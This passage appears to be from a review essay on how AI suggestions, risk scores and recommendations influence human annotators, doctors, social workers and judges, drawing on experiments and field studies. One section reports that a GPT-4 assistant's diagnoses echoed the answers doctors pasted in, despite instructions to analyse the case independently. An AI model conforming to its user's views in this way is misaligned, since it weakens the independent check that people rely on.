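The terms stand for the cases where both annotators adopt the label, only one does, and neither does. For illustration, we can treat the kappas as plain agreement rates, so that *r* is 0.57, and assume that the model agrees with unaided annotators half the time. An adoption rate of 0.35 would then raise agreement between annotators only to 0.59, the observed figure, but would raise agreement with the model from 0.50 to about 0.68. Annotators who adopt the suggestion agree with each other but disagree more often with those who don't, and the two effects nearly cancel. The dataset's final kappa of 0.94 in both settings is even less informative, because it was calculated after a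 filtering step.

A better check compares assisted annotators with unassisted ones. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that an expert with suggestions and one without agreed as well as two experts without suggestions. This is reassuring about the quality of the labels, but the suggestions could still have strongly influenced the annotators. If assisted annotators adopt a suggestion with probability *p* and otherwise label as they would have without it, agreement between the two groups would be *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*, where *q* is the model's agreement with people and *r* is people's agreement with each other. When *q* equals *r*, the result is *r* for any adoption rate.

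Repeated checks of the same label have a related weakness, because successive reviewers may approve it for the same bad reason, such as a preference for the longer of two answers. *JABER* (2026), a method for deciding when a label needs another review, allows for this possibility. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and reviewers approve 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. Two independent approvals raise the chance to about 95%. If the second reviewer shares the first one's bias and would always reach the same verdict, the chance stays at the 88% reached after one approval.

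### What people miss without suggestions

The strongest argument for suggesting labels is that unaided annotators overlook some. With 20 possible labels for every quote, a tired crowdworker can easily forget one. The label about basing decisions on data may therefore be correct for some of the 15 or more quotes that gained it.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of such omissions at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators label short sentences by what they imply about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. The researchers compared old labels with carefully revised ones. For eight of the nine attributes, more than 90% of the old labels were right, but they often covered only about half of the sentences that should have had them. A language model had identified some of the missing cases, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

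The true rate of omissions is probably lower than that, because the team chose about twice as many sentences on which the model and the old labels disagreed as sentences on which they agreed. Suppose annotators had caught 90 of 100 vegetarian sentences and the model had caught them all. A sample containing the 10 missed sentences and only 5 of the others would put the annotators' recall at 33% instead of 90%. The team had also revised the definitions with a language model's help. The label "adult", for example, came to include sentences about professional and financial responsibilities, so some apparent omissions were correct under the older, vaguer instructions.

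Gao and colleagues cite the experiments by Choi's and Schroeder's teams as their reason for showing model outputs only after annotators have made a first judgment. An expert then reviews selected disagreements. This can catch omissions while keeping a record of the annotators' unaided judgments, although the model's outputs may still influence the expert's final decision.

Labels don't always get worse, even when annotators see the suggestion from the start. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators analyse Czech sentences, some from scratch and some by correcting a parser's output. Without other aids, the annotators got both the dependency and the relation right for 94.5% of words from scratch and 95.0% with the parser. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.5 points either way, so pre-annotation could still have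 lowered accuracy by up to a point, but not by a large amount. It also made the annotators faster and more consistent.

Parser accuracy probably explains much of the contrast with Berzak's students. The Czech parser was right for about 91% of words on similar text, while the English parsers managed about 82% on learners' essays, which differed from their training data. If annotators adopt wrong suggestions at the same rate, halving the number of wrong suggestions also halves the number of errors they adopt. A good parser also leaves annotators more time for the difficult words.

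Suggested labels can help annotators avoid an omission only if the model doesn't make the same one. GPT-4's topic list would not have reminded Choi's experts about policing and surveillance, and a person who is busy checking proposed labels may be less likely to notice a missing one. A project can test for this by comparing how often assisted and unassisted annotators add labels that the model didn't suggest.

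## Experiments on when and how the number is shown

An organisation can try to reduce anchoring without giving up its AI system by asking people for their own answer before they see the score, giving them more time, warning them that the system makes mistakes, or displaying the output differently. To test these remedies, researchers keep the case and the AI's output the same and change only the procedure. A remedy that makes people follow the AI less tends to help them when the AI is wrong and hurt them when it is right, so researchers need to measure its effects separately in each case.

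### Answering before seeing the score

Fogliato and colleagues found that people who saw a score immediately ended up further from it than people who had committed to an answer before seeing it. This is the opposite of what would be expected if early exposure to a score strengthened its influence.

In one experiment, 531 Mechanical Turk workers read short profiles of offenders from Pennsylvania, estimated each offender's chance of being arrested again within three years, and predicted whether it would happen. After 14 practice cases with feedback on the outcome, they judged 25 more with a statistical model's help. About half saw the model's estimate together with the profile. The others answered from the profile alone, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

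The provisional answers were 18.8 percentage points away from the model's estimates on average. People who saw the estimate at once ended up 16.1 points away, 14% closer than the provisional answers, and people who answered before seeing it ended up 13.3 points away, 29% closer.

Fogliato and colleagues conclude that participants did not anchor on the model. A more cautious reading is that showing the estimate early did not increase its influence. People may take a chance to revise as a hint that they should change something, while participants who spent little time on each case (the median was ten seconds) could easily skip a number beside the profile. Participants who answered before seeing the estimate also reported adjusting more of their risk estimates because of the model (59%, against 36% in the other group). The statistical tests treat all of one person's answers as independent, so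 they overstate how certain the difference is.

Both groups probably gave the model too little weight. The model had used all the information in the profiles and more, so participants had little to add and the benchmark weight was close to 1. But the group that moved closer to the model's estimates did not make better yes-or-no predictions. Participants who answered before seeing the estimate were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for those who saw it at once.

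Answering before seeing the number did help slightly in a 2019 experiment. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and 732 predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. The table gives accuracy as 1 minus the squared error, the score used in *Disparate Interactions*.

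| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Estimate shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own answer first, before seeing the estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Own answer first, after seeing the estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Most of this improvement appeared before people saw the model's estimate for the case. When people judged defendants, their first answers were 0.022 better than those of people who never saw the model, and seeing the estimate added another 0.010. Green and Chen suggest that participants learned from the estimates on earlier cases. Across conditions, groups that copied the model's number more often also predicted better. Answering first therefore seems to have helped by training people, and there is little sign that it helped by reducing anchoring.

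This learning also makes weight of advice harder to interpret. After a few cases, earlier AI outputs have already influenced a person's "first estimate", so it no longer shows what they would have said without the AI. If the provisional answers that Fogliato and colleagues collected had shifted towards the model's in this way, the true reductions in distance were larger than 14% and 29%.

Answering first did not make people better at telling good estimates from bad ones. Green and Chen checked whether participants relied more on the model when its estimate scored better, and found no such relationship among those who answered first. However, this test is very demanding because the score depends on an outcome that nobody can know from reading the file. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 if he doesn't. People could therefore fail the test and still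 notice a plainly absurd estimate.

The procedure did reduce a racial difference. When the estimate appeared with the case, people departed from it in a direction that was on average 2.3 percentage points harsher for black defendants than for white ones, compared with 0.6 points when they answered first. Green and Chen also report that the racial disparity in the score's influence fell by more than 80%, but they measured influence from each person's own first answer in one condition and from another group's average answer in the other, so the disparities in the two conditions aren't comparable. Fogliato and colleagues found no racial difference in how people used the model.

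### Order and altered scores test different claims

These results are compatible with the experiment in which altered COMPAS scores substantially moved people's ratings. Altering the score measures how much it influences ratings, while changing the order measures whether that influence is stronger when people see the score early.

An experiment that varies only whether people see a risk score before or after forming their own view will find no difference if the score influences everyone equally in both cases, even if that influence is strong (for example, a weight of advice of 0.4). Participants in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues did respond to the model's estimates, since those who answered before seeing them had an average weight of advice of 0.37.

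Distance from the model's number is also an imperfect measure of pull. Someone who considers a case twice may give a steadier answer the second time, and steadier answers lie closer to a reasonable model's estimate even if the person ignores it. Randomly raising or lowering the model's number in both orders would avoid this problem by letting the experimenter calculate the pull separately for each order.

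### When the AI sees the person's answer first

*From Tool to Teammate* compared doctors who consulted an AI from the start with doctors who answered first and then consulted it. The 70 American doctors worked on written cases based on real patients, and the AI was a version of GPT-4 set up to give its own diagnoses and then compare them with the doctor's. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after consulting it, a difference of 3 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Before consulting the AI, the answer-first group scored 75% using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed.

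Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs confirmation. The result would make sense if doctors follow the AI more when they see its opinion early, because the AI alone scored at least as high as the doctors using it (90% in the study's abstract, 87% in its results section).

Among doctors who answered first, consulting the AI raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The trial doesn't report whether the AI's advice was wrong in those 12 cases, so it can't show whether either order protects doctors from bad advice. The study cites earlier work in radiology as evidence that AI output is more persuasive when it comes first.

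Asking doctors to answer first created a different problem. They pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the AI's output then followed those answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. In 48% of a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's. When the AI had seen only the case, its list contained all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group 3% of the time.

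Some of that agreement could be reasonable, because a doctor's list of diagnoses is evidence about the patient. But it makes the AI less useful as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor puts the risk of a disease at 30% and the AI's independent estimate would be 70%. If the AI moves halfway to her answer, it displays 50%. If she then moves halfway to that number, she ends at 40% instead of the 50% she would have reached after seeing 70%. She also sees a disagreement of 20 points instead of 40, so she may feel more confident than she should. Software could avoid this by having the model analyse the case in a separate conversation that doesn't include the doctor's answer, and showing her the result after she has committed to her answer.

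### More time to disagree

*Deciding Fast and Slow* tested whether extra time weakens the influence of wrong advice. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using advice from an AI and ten facts such as absences and past failures. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which it had that accuracy. In the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. They chose cases of medium difficulty for these reversals so that participants had a fair chance of spotting the error.

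Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case, depending on the block, and could not move on early. They disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The 95% confidence interval for this trend runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, so the true effect could be very small. Disagreement stayed at about 10% for every time limit on the 28 cases with unaltered predictions, so extra time seems to have done little harm when the advice was good.

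However, extra time seems to have done little to help people find the AI's natural errors. The AI's overall accuracy of 58% implies that it was wrong on about seven of the 28 unaltered cases. If people had caught many more of those errors when given more time, they should have disagreed with the AI more often on the unaltered cases too.

The researchers interpret the trend as people adjusting further from an anchor, but people may also read the profile better when they have more time. Under the formula for suggested labels, the share who reject a wrong prediction is (1 − *p*) × *k*, where *p* is the chance they adopt the AI's answer outright and *k* is their unaided accuracy on these cases. A rise from 48% to 67% could mean that *p* fell from 0.40 to 0.16 while *k* stayed at 0.80, or equally that *p* stayed at 0.20 while *k* rose from 0.60 to 0.84. Only the fall in *p* would mean that people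 responded less to the AI. Testing a group without AI at each time limit would distinguish the two explanations.

### Was it a bias to follow the AI?

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that these participants behaved reasonably, because the researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate and the practice cases confirmed it. Collins notes that disagreement measures only the final choice, so a participant who adjusted from an anchor would look the same as one who deferred to the AI unless there was a clear reason not to. He also suspects an error in the published chart, because 10% disagreement on the unaltered cases seems far too low.

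A second experiment with 479 people allows a rough check of the argument. One group worked without AI and was right on 61.9% of cases. If someone that accurate receives advice that really is 85% accurate, with errors unrelated to theirs, the AI will be right in about 78% of their disagreements, so following it is sensible unless something about the case suggests otherwise. The actual AI was right on 60% of cases, and the published figures imply that it was right in only about 48% of its disagreements with people working alone. Participants who deferred to it were therefore acting sensibly given what they had been told, but the information was false.

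The objection doesn't undermine the test of whether extra time makes people reject more planted errors, because the researchers randomised the order of the time limits. The experiments also show what can happen when a vendor overstates a system's accuracy. But like other experiments that mislead participants about the AI, they can't establish how much of the participants' agreement with it was anchoring.

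Collins also observes that whenever a procedure made people follow less of the AI's bad advice, they followed less of its good advice too. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Let *c* be the share of its outputs that are right, *b* the gain in people's accuracy when it is wrong, and *g* the loss when it is right. The procedure improves overall accuracy only if:

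(1 − *c*) × *b* > *c* × *g*

If an AI is right 60% of the time, a 6-point loss on good advice cancels a procedure's 9-point gain on bad advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a 1-point loss on good advice is enough to cancel the same gain.

The second experiment tested a remedy that gave people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. One group also saw a label showing whether the confidence was low or high. When the AI was wrong with low confidence, people who saw the label were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who had 18 seconds for every case. People working without the AI were right on 61.8% of these cases, so the AI's advice made people much less accurate even when they saw the label.

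Such cases made up a quarter of the total, so the 7.4-point gain should have raised overall accuracy by about 1.9 points. The actual difference was 0.4 points (61.9% against 61.5%), so people who saw the label did worse on the remaining cases. These overall differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the trade-off Collins describes.

People whose time limits varied with the AI's confidence, but who weren't told why, agreed with only 84% of its high-confidence predictions, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random time limits. The researchers suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because they always got extra time when its confidence was low.

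The same trade-off applies to interfaces that force people to think before they accept advice, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first. *Deciding Fast and Slow* cites a 2021 paper on these "cognitive forcing functions" by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. According to its title, they can reduce over-reliance on AI. Reducing over-reliance helps only when the advice is bad, so an organisation whose system is usually right also needs to know how much good advice its staff would reject.

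### Warnings about AI error

Warnings are easier to provide than extra time, and some experiments have measured their effects on good and bad advice separately. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of tissue for a fictional disease. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. The supposed AI was right on 50 of 60 images. It was always wrong on images with one mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more images without AI.

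In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The next two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table compares errors on the mix that the AI got wrong with errors on the mirror-image mix, which it got right. The last column gives errors on the first mix after the AI was turned off.

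| Experiment and group | AI wrong | AI right, mirror-image mix | AI later off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: never had AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning cut errors on bad advice from 30% to 17% without increasing errors on good advice. The trade-off that Collins observed did not appear, probably because participants could check the AI's answer by looking at the image. Someone predicting whether a student will pass has no similar way to spot a wrong answer, so if they are sceptical of the AI, they doubt its right predictions as well as its wrong ones.

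But the warning helped much less when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment. Warned participants followed bad advice on 32% of the relevant images and unwarned participants on 35%, not a significant difference. People who never had AI advice misclassified only 4% of these images, so the wrong recommendations caused most of the errors, even among people who had just read that the AI might be wrong. This is good evidence of undue influence, because almost everyone could classify the images unaided and the benchmark weight was therefore close to zero.

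The third experiment also measured the benefit of correct recommendations, which reduced errors on the mirror-image mix from 13% to between 3% and 5%. Over all 60 images, people without AI made about two errors, while both groups with AI made about four. Although the AI was right five times out of six, it made people less accurate overall because they rarely needed its help.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the AI's influence even after the AI was off, because unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI, while warned participants did not. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing warned and unwarned participants directly, and that difference (15% against 24%) was not significant. The second experiment gives better evidence of a lasting benefit.

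The evidence that wording matters is also weak. The groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct", which describe the same accuracy, did not differ significantly, although the abstract says that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy.

Ignorance of the AI's errors doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In the third experiment, 81% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors, and those participants estimated the error rate at 19% on average, close to the true 17%, so a warning couldn't have added much to what they already knew. A warning might work better if it identified which images the AI tends to get wrong, since participants could then look harder at those and accept the rest.

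### Defaults, explanations and feedback

Green and Chen also varied how people saw the model's estimate. In one condition, the answer form already had the model's number filled in. In another, participants read which facts had raised or lowered the estimate. Neither change made predictions significantly better or worse than showing the number alone.

The explanations had inconsistent effects on how well people told good estimates from bad ones. For loans, people who saw explanations relied more on the model when its estimate scored better, which happened in no other condition in either setting. For defendants, they relied on the model less when its estimate scored better.

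Telling participants the actual outcome after each case made their predictions worse. They scored 0.751 for defendants and 0.779 for loans, compared with 0.774 and 0.802 for people who saw the plain estimate. Participants apparently responded to the yes-or-no outcomes by giving more extreme predictions. For defendants, the share who gave exactly the model's number fell from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% afterwards. By that measure, feedback weakened the model's influence, but it also removed most of the benefit of having the model.

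### Percentages and verdicts

Whether the AI displays a probability or a yes-or-no prediction can change which human answers it influences. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants saw only the model's percentage. Those who had answered before seeing it then changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions, but agreement with the model's implied prediction (yes above 50%, no below) rose by only 3.7 percentage points, so about a third of the changes must have been away from the model's prediction. In the bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants saw a yes-or-no prediction, and 87% of changes were towards it.

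The likely reason is that people don't convert percentages into predictions as the model's designers do. Fogliato and colleagues found that when participants put an offender's chance of rearrest below 50%, they still predicted a rearrest in 26% of cases. Someone who thinks this way can take a displayed risk of 40% as a reason to predict a rearrest. These participants would appear to respond substantially to the model in an experiment that recorded only percentages, but hardly at all in one that recorded only yes-or-no answers.

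### Ranges in place of single numbers

A range could help people decide how much weight to give an estimate, because it shows how large the AI's errors usually are. None of the experiments above replaced the AI's number with a range. The low and high confidence labels in *Deciding Fast and Slow* come closest. People who saw them rejected more of the AI's low-confidence errors but apparently did slightly worse in other cases.

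According to the benchmark weight, clinicians should rely less on an AI's estimate when its displayed range is wider. Suppose a clinician's own errors have a spread of 15 points and are unrelated to the AI's, and the displayed range extends one spread on either side of the AI's estimate. If the AI displays 60% to 80%, its spread is 10 points and she should give the midpoint a weight of 0.69. If it displays 40% to 100%, the midpoint is still 70%, but the spread is 30 points and the weight should fall to 0.20. An experimenter could show different clinicians different midpoints at each width and compare the pulls. If the pull were the same for narrow and wide ranges, the clinicians would be using the midpoint and ignoring the width.

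A range also adds two numbers that could act as anchors. A clinician who would have said 30% on her own might stop at 40% because it is the bottom of the range. The experiment would therefore need a group that sees the same midpoint with its typical error described in words.

Ranges and confidence labels can help people rely less on bad advice without also relying less on good advice only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong. The published accuracy rates for the second experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* imply that the AI made 16 errors in 40 cases, six of them with high confidence. People working alone were right on only 30% of those six, so neither the label nor their own judgment was much help in avoiding the AI's errors.

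## Evidence from systems in use

Unlike most participants in experiments, real decision-makers have usually done the job for years, see far more than a short profile, and can harm someone if they make a mistake. It would be unethical to show them false scores about real children or defendants, so researchers have instead studied events that changed what decision-makers saw without changing the cases, such as a software fault, a new law or an update to an algorithm. One court also allowed a randomised trial.

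### A fault in a child-welfare score

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to an altered-number test. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, meaning a social worker will investigate. Since August 2016, workers have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates, from county records, how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

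De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when the software miscalculated some of these scores. Faulty database queries had returned zeros in place of parts of some families' histories. Other inputs differed because information about the adults changed as a case developed. Recalculating the scores gave the researchers two numbers for each report, the shown score that the worker saw and the assessed score that should have appeared. Most pairs were equal or close, but some were far apart.

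The analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that workers had no discretion over. Workers clearly used the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports in both periods, but after the introduction they screened in more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the others. The screen-in rate for reports with an assessed score in the mandatory range rose from 58% to 71%.

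Workers also departed from the score more often when it was wrong:

| Reports | Screened in |
|---|---|
| Shown score 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Shown score 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Later investigations supported these choices. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, but to 15% of the others.

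### Did the wrong numbers have any pull?

The comparisons in the table keep the displayed number roughly the same while the cases differ, whereas an altered-number test changes the number for the same case. They show that workers used other information, but they don't rule out that the displayed number influenced them. A worker who moved her estimate 40% of the way toward every displayed score would still screen in more of the underestimated reports, because her initial estimate of their risk would be higher.

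Measuring the shown score's influence requires comparing reports with similar assessed scores but different shown scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this comparison for reports whose assessed score was in the mandatory range. Workers screened in these reports at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the shown score for removal was more than 12 points too low. The shown score's influence appears to have been close to zero, whereas altered COMPAS scores moved crowdworkers' ratings by at least a third of the displayed difference.

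This is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71%. If high scores on the screen had caused the rise, the rate should have stayed near 58% where the screen showed a low score. Workers may have learned from the tool which family histories go with high risk, and then recognised them even when the score was wrong. Alternatively, the underestimated reports may have been more serious in other ways, because the fault did not affect families at random. Losing a record of earlier investigations can lower a family's score only if the family has such a record.

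The evidence on inflated scores is less reassuring. Below the top of the scale, workers screened in reports with inflated scores about as often as reports that correctly had the same score, as would be expected if they were following the number. They also screened in 57% of the reports mistakenly labelled mandatory. Nobody knows how many of these they would have screened in without the label, because the researchers couldn't recreate the fault for reports made before the tool existed.

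These workers could catch errors that crowdworkers in the COMPAS experiment could not, because they had the allegation and the county's records, including the history that the software had dropped. A low score beside a long history would have looked odd to them. They would have no such clue if a model used all the facts but weighted them badly. The workers had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

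Professionals catch some kinds of error better than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentence recommendations that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were too low, and tended to discount those that were too high.

### A randomised trial with one judge

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report what they believe is the first randomised trial of risk scores in real court decisions. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person may sign a promise to return, called a signature bond, or must deposit cash. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the person's risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A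 formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail.

Clerks gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only in even-numbered cases. Case numbers followed the order of arrival and prosecutors couldn't manipulate them, so the assignment was effectively random.

The printout barely changed the overall results. In the 1,891 cases analysed so far, the judge granted a signature bond 74.8% of the time without it and 74.4% with it. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions, as accuracy did in the COMPAS experiment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions in the same trial with the recommendations:

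| Recommendation | Judge required cash, no printout | Judge required cash, printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both directions, and the two shifts almost cancelled out. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, from 69.9% to 75.5% (standard error 2.0 points). By the adoption formula used for suggested labels, the judge adopted the recommendation in about 19% of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed (5.6 ÷ 30.1, with a margin of error from about 6% to 32%). Participants in the laboratory bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also gave up about a fifth of their disagreements.

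The 19% measures the effect of the whole printout, which included a summary of the person's criminal history, so the trial can't show how much of the shift came from the scores, the recommendation or the summary. The judge also always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

It is also hard to tell whether the shift improved decisions. If the judge requires cash, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation partly solves it, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If more of these people received signature bonds in the group with printouts, the judge must have needlessly required cash from fewer of them.

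In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, cases with a signature bond and no new crime made up 52.4% of the group without printouts and 53.1% of the group with them. Cases with a signature bond and a new crime made up 22.4% without printouts and 21.3% with them. Together, these differences imply 1.7 percentage points fewer mistakes with the printout. The same calculation for missed court dates gives 0.8 points more mistakes. Each result has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful improvement or a harmful effect.

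Ben-Michael and colleagues also find that following every recommendation would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have caused no trouble. The judge therefore seems to have had good reason to reject many of the recommendations.

### How one printout can affect another case

The trial's calculations assume no interference between cases, meaning that showing the judge a printout in one case doesn't change the decision in another. Imai and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because they included only each person's first arrest during the study. That prevents a defendant's earlier hearing from affecting a later one, but the same judge decided all the cases and could remember what earlier printouts said.

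Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that judges try to be consistent, so a judge who sees scores in only some cases may ignore them. In one of their models, the judge follows every recommendation if more than a certain share of earlier cases came with one, and otherwise follows none. If that threshold were 60%, a trial that provided recommendations in half of the cases would find no effect, even though providing them in every case would eliminate all disagreement with them.

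In Raji and Liu's other models, the judge becomes less responsive after seeing many high-risk predictions, because the capacity to act on them is limited, or after seeing many predictions turn out wrong. They simulate the consequences using the Dane County data. The simulation shows how a trial could mislead, but it isn't evidence that the Dane County judge behaved in any of these ways.

Learning would also distort the result. Suppose a judge who had never seen a printout would agree with the recommendations 66% of the time. After a few months of seeing printouts in half the cases, the judge knows what the tool tends to flag, and agrees 70% of the time without a printout and 76% with one. The trial would measure an effect of 6 points, when the tool's full effect was 10. Green and Chen found signs of such learning in the laboratory, and it could also explain why Allegheny County's workers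 caught high-risk reports that had low scores.

Researchers can measure interference by randomly assigning judges as well as cases, but this needs many judges, and the Dane County trial had only one. Some judges would see printouts in none of their cases, some in half and some in all. Comparing the cases without printouts between the first two groups would show whether seeing scores in other cases had changed the judges' decisions.

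### A recommendation added to an unchanged score

A change in Kentucky law let researchers study the effect of a recommendation separately from the score behind it. Court officers there used a checklist to calculate a risk score from 0 to 24, then phoned a judge, who usually set bail within minutes. Judges heard only the risk level: low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

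Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 decisions from a period in which the checklist stayed the same. When judges received a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, the share released this way rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk cases. The recommendation was based on risk levels the judges already knew, so it should have had no effect if they cared only about the risk information. Without it, they would have required money from about 69% of these defendants, so they followed it in roughly 22% of the cases where they would otherwise have decided differently.

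Albright then compared defendants just below the cutoff, with 13 points, to the much like defendants just above it, with 14. After June 2011, only those with 13 came with a recommendation, and they were 13.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of that gap had other causes, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for these defendants, and those just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of almost half on the 16% release rate just above the cutoff. About 70% of defendants just below the cutoff still had to post money or stay in jail.

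The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. Albright estimated how often judges had already considered it by using the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The results suggest that they had done so in about 81% of cases. Accounting for this reduces the estimated effect near the high-risk cutoff to 6.2 points. These estimates rely on only three months of data from before the law, so they are less certain than the overall rise of 15 points.

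### Reputational cover

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a violent crime, the public can see the mistake, but a judge who followed a recommendation can point to the legislature that wrote it. If the judge sets money bail and the person stays in jail, nobody can see whether that person would have been harmless.

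Simplifying Albright's model, a judge releases someone without money bail if:

chance of misconduct × cost of blame < chance of detention under money bail × cost of detention

Suppose a judge gives detention a weight of 1 and blame for a crime a weight of 4. If money bail leads to detention half the time, its expected weight is 0.5, so the judge releases people whose risk is below 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the weight of blame, the limit rises to 25%. The judge now releases a defendant with a 20% risk, although the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

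This would be influence but not anchoring in the psychological sense, because nobody's judgment of risk has moved towards a number. The mandatory label in Allegheny County may have worked similarly, because a worker who closed a labelled report needed a supervisor's approval and would presumably have had more to explain if the child were later hurt.

The evidence for reputational cover is indirect. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that the law forced them to release people, but the Kentucky data show only that the recommendation changed decisions. The recommendation may also have changed judges' estimates of risk. The risk levels ranked defendants without indicating how risky each one was, so a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants could have suggested that their risk was lower than judges had supposed. Some judges may also have followed the recommendation because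 they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy.

Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Albright suggests that recommendations protect judges less from political criticism in racially mixed places. But judges with more Black defendants could also differ from other judges in many other ways, such as how much they trust the tool.

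Different data could separate reputational cover from anchoring:

| What researchers could do | If judges anchor on the number | If judges want cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ask privately for the judge's own risk estimate | The estimate moves towards the number | The estimate stays put, but the decision changes |
| Change the number and keep the recommendation | Decisions change | Decisions barely change |
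| Change the recommendation and keep the number | Decisions barely change | Decisions change |
| Compare judges who face re-election with judges who are retiring | Similar effects | A larger effect for judges who face re-election |

Judges' private estimates of risk would be the most useful data. Kentucky's records contain the decision but not the judge's estimate of the risk, so they can't show whether the recommendation changed her beliefs or only her willingness to act on them. Courts could collect these estimates for a random sample of cases without changing any score, although writing down an estimate might affect the decision.

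### Whether the influence lasts

The effect in Kentucky faded. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which examined the same reform, notes that there had been almost no evidence on how risk assessment affects jailing, crime or racial disparities. According to The Intercept (2020), the study found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. This fits Albright's result, because a 15-point rise among the 90% of defendants at low or moderate risk is 13.5 points overall. More than half of the increase had disappeared by early 2016, and Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

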